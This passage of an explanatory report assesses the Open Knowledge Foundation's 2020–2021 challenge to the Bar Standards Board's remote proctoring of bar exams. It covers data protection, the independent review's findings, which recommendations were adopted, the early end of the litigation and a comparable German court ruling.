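| Security | Data sent over the internet "may not be secure" | Pearson VUE encrypted data in storage and in transit |
| Transfers to the US | Relied on the EU-US Privacy Shield | Its privacy notice cited standard contractual clauses |

OKF asked how the BSB knew that Pearson VUE had followed the stricter rules, and argued that candidates could not tell which rules applied. The Stack later quoted the independent review, which found that Pearson VUE had agreed in writing not to reuse candidates' data but that the BSB had not explicitly told candidates this. There is therefore no evidence that Pearson VUE reused candidates' ID images, although they had reason to think it might.

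The reuse term also affected who was legally responsible. A company that handles data only on a client's instructions is a "processor", but one that also uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving its software, becomes a "controller" for that use. Barrio (2022) argues in *Legal and Pedagogical Issues with Online Exam Proctoring* that proctoring systems often blur this distinction.

The short retention periods protected privacy but made it harder to complain. The BSB asked candidates to report problems within 24 hours, partly because data protection law gave it only a short time to see exam records.

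The problem with data transfers is the best documented. The Privacy Shield allowed companies to send personal data from the EU to the United States. The BSB cited it in its guide on 14 July 2020, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down two days later. European regulators allowed no grace period, yet Pearson VUE's policy still relied on the Privacy Shield in January 2021. The BSB had said in October that it was working with the company to change this. OKF concluded that the transfers had no legal basis, but this went too far, because the court had left standard contractual clauses available to organisations that checked how well the clauses protected the data. If the contract with Pearson VUE contained such clauses, the transfers may have been lawful.

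### What happened to candidates and what OKF inferred

OKF's most serious allegation was that face matching might work less well for people with darker skin. It had good reason to worry, but no evidence that this happened in the August exams. The 2018 study it cited examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photo, not software that checks whether two photos show the same person. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* described a New York law student who suspected that exam software had failed to identify him because of his dark skin, but he was using Examplify, not Pearson VUE's software.

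OKF's submission said it was "as yet unknown" whether non-white students had greater difficulty. It argued that the anxiety of undergoing a check with a reputation for racial bias was itself a harm. It also cited research suggesting that an algorithm's result can influence the person who reviews it, so Pearson VUE's manual check might not have corrected every error. Finding out whether non-white students had greater difficulty would have required comparing how often the automated check failed for candidates of different ethnic groups. In December 2020, the BSB's lawyers told OKF that the BSB did not intend to analyse the exams' negative outcomes by protected characteristic, because future exams would run differently.

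There is more evidence about religious dress, though it is second-hand. Foulkes told The Stack that staff had told a woman to remove her hijab because the software would not detect her face properly. She asked for a female invigilator, but staff could not guarantee one, and she withdrew from the exam. In January 2021 OKF wrote that it "appears" Muslim women had to remove their veils. The following month it wrote that they "were forced to remove their hijabs". The difference matters because a hijab normally leaves the face visible, whereas a face veil would have to come off for any photo ID check, though an exam hall could have arranged for a woman to do the check in private.

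The BSB's guide documents the ban on toilet breaks, and RollOnFriday reported that one candidate had used a bucket. It is less clear whether software analysed candidates' behaviour during the exam, as OKF alleged. The BSB's guide described the system as a combination of AI and live monitoring, but it explained only one specific use of AI, checking identity. OKF itself wrote that it was unclear which technologies the system used.

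### The eight recommendations

OKF ended its submission with eight recommendations:

1. Regulate course providers' online exams to protect data and promote diversity.
2. Suspend remote proctoring until the BSB has resolved the privacy and equality problems.
3. Open the technology to scrutiny where possible, and always explain it to candidates.
4. Make the exams open-book, or consider other ways to supervise them.
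5. Collect equality data and review the effects of remote proctoring on different groups.
6. Publish the 2020 DPIA, and require course providers to carry out and publish their own.
7. Set clear, consistent data protection standards for everyone who runs the exams.
8. Involve students in choosing and designing future exam technology.

The BSB had already rejected uninvigilated open-book exams. It argued that it could not confirm who was taking them or prevent candidates from working together. Its questions were also designed for closed-book exams, so it would have had to rewrite them and probably raise the pass mark. These were good reasons not to change the format between April and August 2020. OKF replied that they were no longer convincing in January 2021, because the BSB had had most of a year to write new questions, but this does not address the concern about cheating.

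OKF proposed instead that course staff supervise small groups over Zoom. Candidates would know who was watching them, and staff who knew them would not need face matching. But staff would still see into candidates' homes, and video calls are less secure than a test centre, according to the guidance OKF quoted. Supervising about 2,200 people in small groups would also have required many staff.

Several of the recommendations addressed the BSB's plan to let course providers run future exams. The BSB's *Parameters for AETO-run computer-based exams during the vocational component* (2020) listed what authorised providers ("AETOs") had to demonstrate before using remote proctoring. OKF welcomed the requirements to comply with the GDPR and explain to candidates how their data would be used, but objected that providers did not have to carry out a DPIA or an EIA. It asked the BSB not to approve any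 provider's plans until the review had reported.

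## What the challenge achieved and why the litigation ended, 2021 to 2026

The BSB published the independent review of the August 2020 exams on 6 May 2021. Rebecca Huxley-Binns, pro-vice-chancellor for education at the University of Hull, led it. She worked with Sarabajaya Kumar, a social scientist and disability activist at University College London whose projects included disability equality and AI (Bar Standards Board, 2021). They reported to a BSB committee of independent non-executive directors. The Bar Standards Board's *Terms of reference of the independent review* set them 14 topics, from the choice of Pearson VUE to the ban on breaks.

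More than 200 students sent complaints to the reviewers. The reviewers also questioned the BSB and Pearson VUE, and heard from the head of IT at Gray's Inn, one of the four societies that barristers join. He had checked several students' internet settings and blamed the exam platform. The full 62-page report no longer seems to be online, so the best evidence of its findings is the press coverage that quoted it and the BSB's response.

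### What the reviewers found

Huxley-Binns and Kumar found that the BSB had been right to take over the exams from the course providers and to hire Pearson VUE to run them on computers. RollOnFriday reported that, because time was short, they also accepted the BSB's decision not to hold a competitive tender. The BSB's chair, Tessa Blackstone, welcomed these findings. She said they also covered remote proctoring and that the reviewers had found no failure of governance. The findings were a setback for OKF, which had blamed most of the problems on two early decisions, including the choice of Pearson VUE's remote system.

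OKF did better on the other decision, which was to keep the exams closed-book. According to Legal Cheek (2021), the reviewers thought this decision and the refusal to allow unsupervised breaks were the two crucial ones, because they left no flexibility when things went wrong.

The BSB had expected anyone who could not sit at a screen for three hours to book a test centre. But social distancing reduced the number of places, and logging in at home could be slow. One candidate waited 75 minutes for an exam to start and spent four and a half hours at the screen. Such delays make OKF's figure of up to five hours without a toilet break more plausible than it would seem from the length of the papers. Mark Neale, the BSB's director general, told the reviewers that a break would have been worth the extra administration and cost.

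The reviewers' main criticism of the BSB concerned disabled candidates. According to Legal Futures' *Review of Bar exam chaos points finger at BSB and Pearson VUE*, nobody had settled whether the BSB, the course providers or Pearson VUE was responsible for reasonable adjustments, the changes that equality law requires for disabled people. Two visually impaired students asked the BSB in May 2020 how it would accommodate them. Until July, it told them that their course providers should arrange this, although Pearson VUE's system could not work with screen-reading software. Pearson VUE gave another candidate who needed adjustments a place in London, although the candidate lived in Belfast. The reviewers concluded that the BSB's approach "fell short" but that only a tribunal could decide whether it had broken the law, the Law Society Gazette reported.

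The reviewers also agreed with OKF that the BSB's equality assessment was too narrow. The BSB had not considered how a ban on breaks would affect people who menstruate, or that childcare problems were more likely to affect women. However, press accounts mention no finding on OKF's most serious allegation, that face matching might work less well for people with darker skin. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the BSB, said in its *LSB response to the BSB publishing an independent review* that the reviewers had found the worst affected groups to be students who needed adjustments, students with little money and international students.

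The reviewers criticised Pearson VUE most harshly. Its telephone booking system for candidates who needed adjustments collapsed on the day it opened, and the reviewers concluded that the company must have had too few proctors. They described its response to their concerns as "surprise and denial". When the BSB asked how many of the 828 people due to sit exams on the first two days had finished, the company started from 830 exams, subtracted 23 and then mentioned 98 "cases", some of which might not have involved a problem. Pearson VUE later apologised and accepted that its handling and communications had fallen short.

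The company's data were so poor that the reviewers could not say with confidence how many exams had gone smoothly, but the results allow a rough check. The Bar Standards Board (2020) reported that 970 students passed civil litigation (64.6%) and 1,028 passed criminal litigation (68.4%), which implies about 1,500 valid results for each paper. About 2,000 students had registered for each, so roughly 75% received a valid result, which matches the Board's estimate of how many exams students completed. Some of the others may not have turned up.

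### The findings on data protection

The reviewers' findings on data protection were the closest to OKF's case. In 2020 the BSB had extended its 2013 aptitude test contract with Pearson VUE instead of negotiating a new one. The contract listed the duties of a data controller and a data processor but did not specify which party was which. The Stack reported that a clause added in 2020 implied Pearson VUE was the processor when it compared candidates' faces with their ID, but that the parties never explicitly agreed this.

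The DPIA did lead to some changes. Pearson VUE promised not to reuse candidates' data after several emails from the data protection officer, who then updated the privacy statement on 22 May 2020, nine days after the BSB's public notice of the exams. Although the DPIA was late, it removed a risk. The promise could not reassure candidates, however, because they had not heard about it.

The reviewers' wording is the best evidence that the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKF) influenced them. In its January submission, OKF wrote that the BSB would have anticipated many of the problems "had an effective DPIA been conducted". Nineteen consecutive words of the review, as quoted by The Stack, match OKF's sentence exactly. Another phrase, about students being "unclear" which protections applied to them, is almost the same in both documents. Unless the reviewers were only summarising OKF's evidence here,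 they had adopted its central argument about the DPIA.

### How many recommendations succeeded

After the review came out, the Open Knowledge Foundation announced that Huxley-Binns had adopted seven of its eight recommendations and that the Bar Standards Board (BSB) had agreed to carry them out. The Foundation did not say which one Huxley-Binns had not adopted. The table compares each recommendation with the findings journalists reported and with the BSB's *Action plan in response to the recommendations in the Review*.

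| OKF's recommendation | Reviewers' related finding | BSB's action plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulate providers' online exams | Responsibilities were unclear | Providers must complete DPIAs and EIAs | Adopted |
| 2. Suspend remote proctoring | It was the right choice in 2020 | Nothing | Not adopted |
| 3. Open the technology to scrutiny and explain it | Candidates did not know which protections applied | A candidate guide and published details of data processing, but no outside access to the technology | Partly adopted |
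| 4. Use open-book exams or other supervision | The closed-book format was a crucial decision | Nothing | Not adopted |
| 5. Collect equality data and review the effects of proctoring | The EIA was too narrow | A review of how the BSB assesses equality, but no new study of the August exams | Partly adopted |
| 6. Publish the 2020 DPIA, and make providers carry out and publish their own | An effective DPIA would have anticipated problems | Providers must complete DPIAs, but nobody has to publish them | Partly adopted |
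| 7. Set consistent data protection standards | The contract left the parties' roles unclear | Clear roles in the BSB's own contracts, but no common standard for providers | Partly adopted |
| 8. Involve students in choosing and designing technology | The BSB should start from the needs of candidates who require adjustments | A student liaison group to advise on accessibility, but with no stated role in choosing technology | Partly adopted |

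By this count, the BSB adopted one recommendation fully and five partly, and rejected or ignored two. OKF can reach seven only by including all five partial adoptions and one of the two recommendations missing from the plan.

OKF's claim was about the review, however, and the BSB acknowledged that its plan did not mention all of the reviewers' recommendations. Huxley-Binns may have asked the BSB to reconsider closed-book exams, for example. She probably did not ask it to suspend remote proctoring, since Blackstone said both reviewers "fully endorse" the plan as meeting their recommendations.

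The most valuable result was that the BSB required providers to complete DPIAs and EIAs with immediate effect, four months after OKF had asked for them. The BSB also trained key staff to prepare DPIAs and promised to pilot major changes "wherever possible". By 27 May it had set up a steering group to oversee the work, according to its board minutes (Bar Standards Board, 2021).

OKF hoped that future students would use the report and the plan to hold the BSB to account. They could at least cite the requirement for a DPIA, but without a duty to publish DPIAs, they might not be able to find out whether a provider had assessed the accuracy of its face matching or had merely filled in a form.

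### Whether the letter caused the review and the pause

OKF claimed more influence over time. In its January 2021 submission, it wrote only that its letter of 9 October "may have informed" parts of the review's terms of reference. A few weeks later, it wrote that the BSB had stopped using remote proctoring and announced an inquiry after receiving the letter. After the review came out, OKF wrote that the BSB had done both "in response". The Digital Freedom Fund went further, describing the inquiry as launched in 2021 "based on" OKF's litigation.

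The dates contradict the later versions. Neale promised an independent "lessons learned review" on 18 August 2020, while students were still sitting the exams and more than seven weeks before OKF's letter (Bar Standards Board, 2020). The Lawyer reported that the promise followed a week of complaints from students and barristers about technical failures, the ban on breaks and demands that some candidates remove a headscarf or turban. The Legal Services Board was also making enquiries at the time, and it later described the review as an important part of the BSB's response.

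The BSB had also stopped using remote proctoring for the next sitting before it heard from OKF. Neale's August statement offered pen-and-paper resits to candidates whose exams had failed. In September the BSB opened the resits to all candidates and set them for 5, 7 and 12 October, Legal Futures reported. Students had therefore already sat two of the three papers when OKF wrote. The BSB's letter gave practical reasons for the decision, saying it had to test about 1,600 students quickly on the whole syllabus. It still wanted a reliable computer-based exam in the longer term.

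OKF may have been referring to the December sitting, and its letter could have affected that decision. But any pause in remote proctoring was short. That same month the BSB invited companies to bid for a new proctoring contract, according to The Stack. It also planned to hand the exams back to course providers from April 2021, and OKF itself found that many of them were scheduling remotely proctored exams.

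OKF's original, modest claim that its letter might have influenced nine of the 14 topics is much more convincing. One of the nine covered effects on groups "beyond those with a disability" and another covered the preparation of a DPIA, both of which were central to OKF's complaint. The BSB received the letter before it appointed Huxley-Binns, whose appointment it announced on 3 November (Bar Standards Board, 2020). It also invited OKF to take part. But others had raised similar points. Students had complained in June about the effects on women and carers, and the barrister Perry had written about data protection in July. Only the BSB's internal records could show whose complaints shaped the list of topics.

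The fund's version also conflicts with OKF's annual report, which dates the grant to December 2020, a month after Huxley-Binns's appointment. Work paid for by the grant therefore cannot have caused the review. The grant may have paid for the submission, which probably affected what the reviewers wrote.

Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) explains that the fund recognises an outcome only with evidence of how the funded work contributed to a change. By the end of 2024, the fund had logged 221 outcomes, of which 179 met its requirements. OKF's influence on the review's data protection findings would have a good chance of meeting this standard, but the claim that OKF brought about the review would not.

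### The early end of the litigation

The Digital Freedom Fund gave OKF €31,594 from a fund for cases arising from the pandemic. The fund spent €594,223 on seven projects, an average of about €85,000 each, so OKF's grant was small by comparison. The money came from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, Luminate and the Sigrid Rausing Trust, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *COVID-19 Litigation Fund Case Studies*.

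OKF planned legal action against several institutions to set a precedent that remote proctoring should be used only if it respects data protection and equality rights. It told the BSB that it intended to sue, but there is no sign that it filed a claim against the BSB or anyone else. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's page, the litigation ended early "for organisational reasons". Neither organisation appears to have explained those reasons.

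As a result, no court considered whether the BSB had carried out its DPIA too late, whether candidates had freely consented or whether the equality assessments were adequate. The review could not take the place of a court ruling. The reviewers had no power to enforce their recommendations, although the Digital Freedom Fund wrote that the BSB "must adhere" to them. The BSB chose to accept them, and the Legal Services Board said it would monitor the BSB's progress.

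In 2021, OKF was also considering a complaint about the BSB to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. It was researching remote proctoring in language tests for migrants and in exams for student doctors. None of this seems to have led to a complaint or a case.

The complaint was probably the most promising of the three, since the regulator can investigate without a court case. Another of the fund's grantees, Defend Digital Me, had complained about the Department for Education's database of school pupils. In October 2020 the regulator published an audit which found that the department had broken the law. Complaints can also stall. The Open Rights Group's complaint about online advertising led to an investigation, but in November 2021 a tribunal refused the group's request to reopen it. A complaint about the BSB would not have set a precedent, but it might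 have produced an official finding on the DPIA.

### The German case that reached judgment

The same pandemic fund paid for a German challenge that did go to court. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that brings strategic cases, received €55,801. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Intrusive impacts of remote proctoring by universities in Germany*, GFF lost twice before it won.

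In 2020 an administrative court refused to temporarily stop the University of Hagen from recording students on video. The judges did not examine the law in detail, because they thought the harm to the student was not serious enough to justify an immediate ban. On 20 October 2022, GFF and a national association of student bodies brought a case against the University of Erfurt in the city's regional court. The plaintiff was Jennifer Kretzschmar, a student who said the software had caused her severe anxiety and that she had no other way to continue her studies. In November 2024 the court rejected her claim, finding that she had suffered no damage.

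Kretzschmar appealed to the Thuringian Higher Regional Court. The university had used Wiseflow, software that used facial recognition to check that the same person stayed in front of the screen. This meant processing biometric data, which the software also sent to Amazon Web Services. In November 2025, the court held that the practice was unlawful and awarded her damages.

The ruling supports OKF's view that face matching in exams raises serious legal problems, but it does not show that OKF would have won. GFF challenged software that kept checking a student's face, whereas the BSB clearly described only one use of AI, an identity check at the start. German students also had few if any alternatives to online exams. BSB candidates could at least ask for a test centre or postpone.

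GFF's campaign had an individual plaintiff who could describe what the software had done to her, and GFF was able to continue for three years after filing the case, including a year on appeal. OKF's campaign influenced a review within seven months of its first letter, and the BSB immediately changed its requirements for providers. GFF's result took much longer, but it gave students a judgment they could cite against other universities.

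### After the challenge

OKF had objected that remote proctoring intruded too far into candidates' lives. Online exams also drew a separate objection, that candidates were cheating. RollOnFriday's *'Today I'm sitting your exam, tomorrow I'm taking your career hahaha!'* reports that the University of London responded to such allegations about its own exams by saying it had used remote proctoring, among other measures, to maintain the integrity of its degrees. Evidence that candidates could still cheat despite proctoring would make its intrusion harder to justify.

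The programme appears to have done no training or legal work and published nothing after 2021, and there is no clear evidence that any part of it still exists within OKF in 2026.
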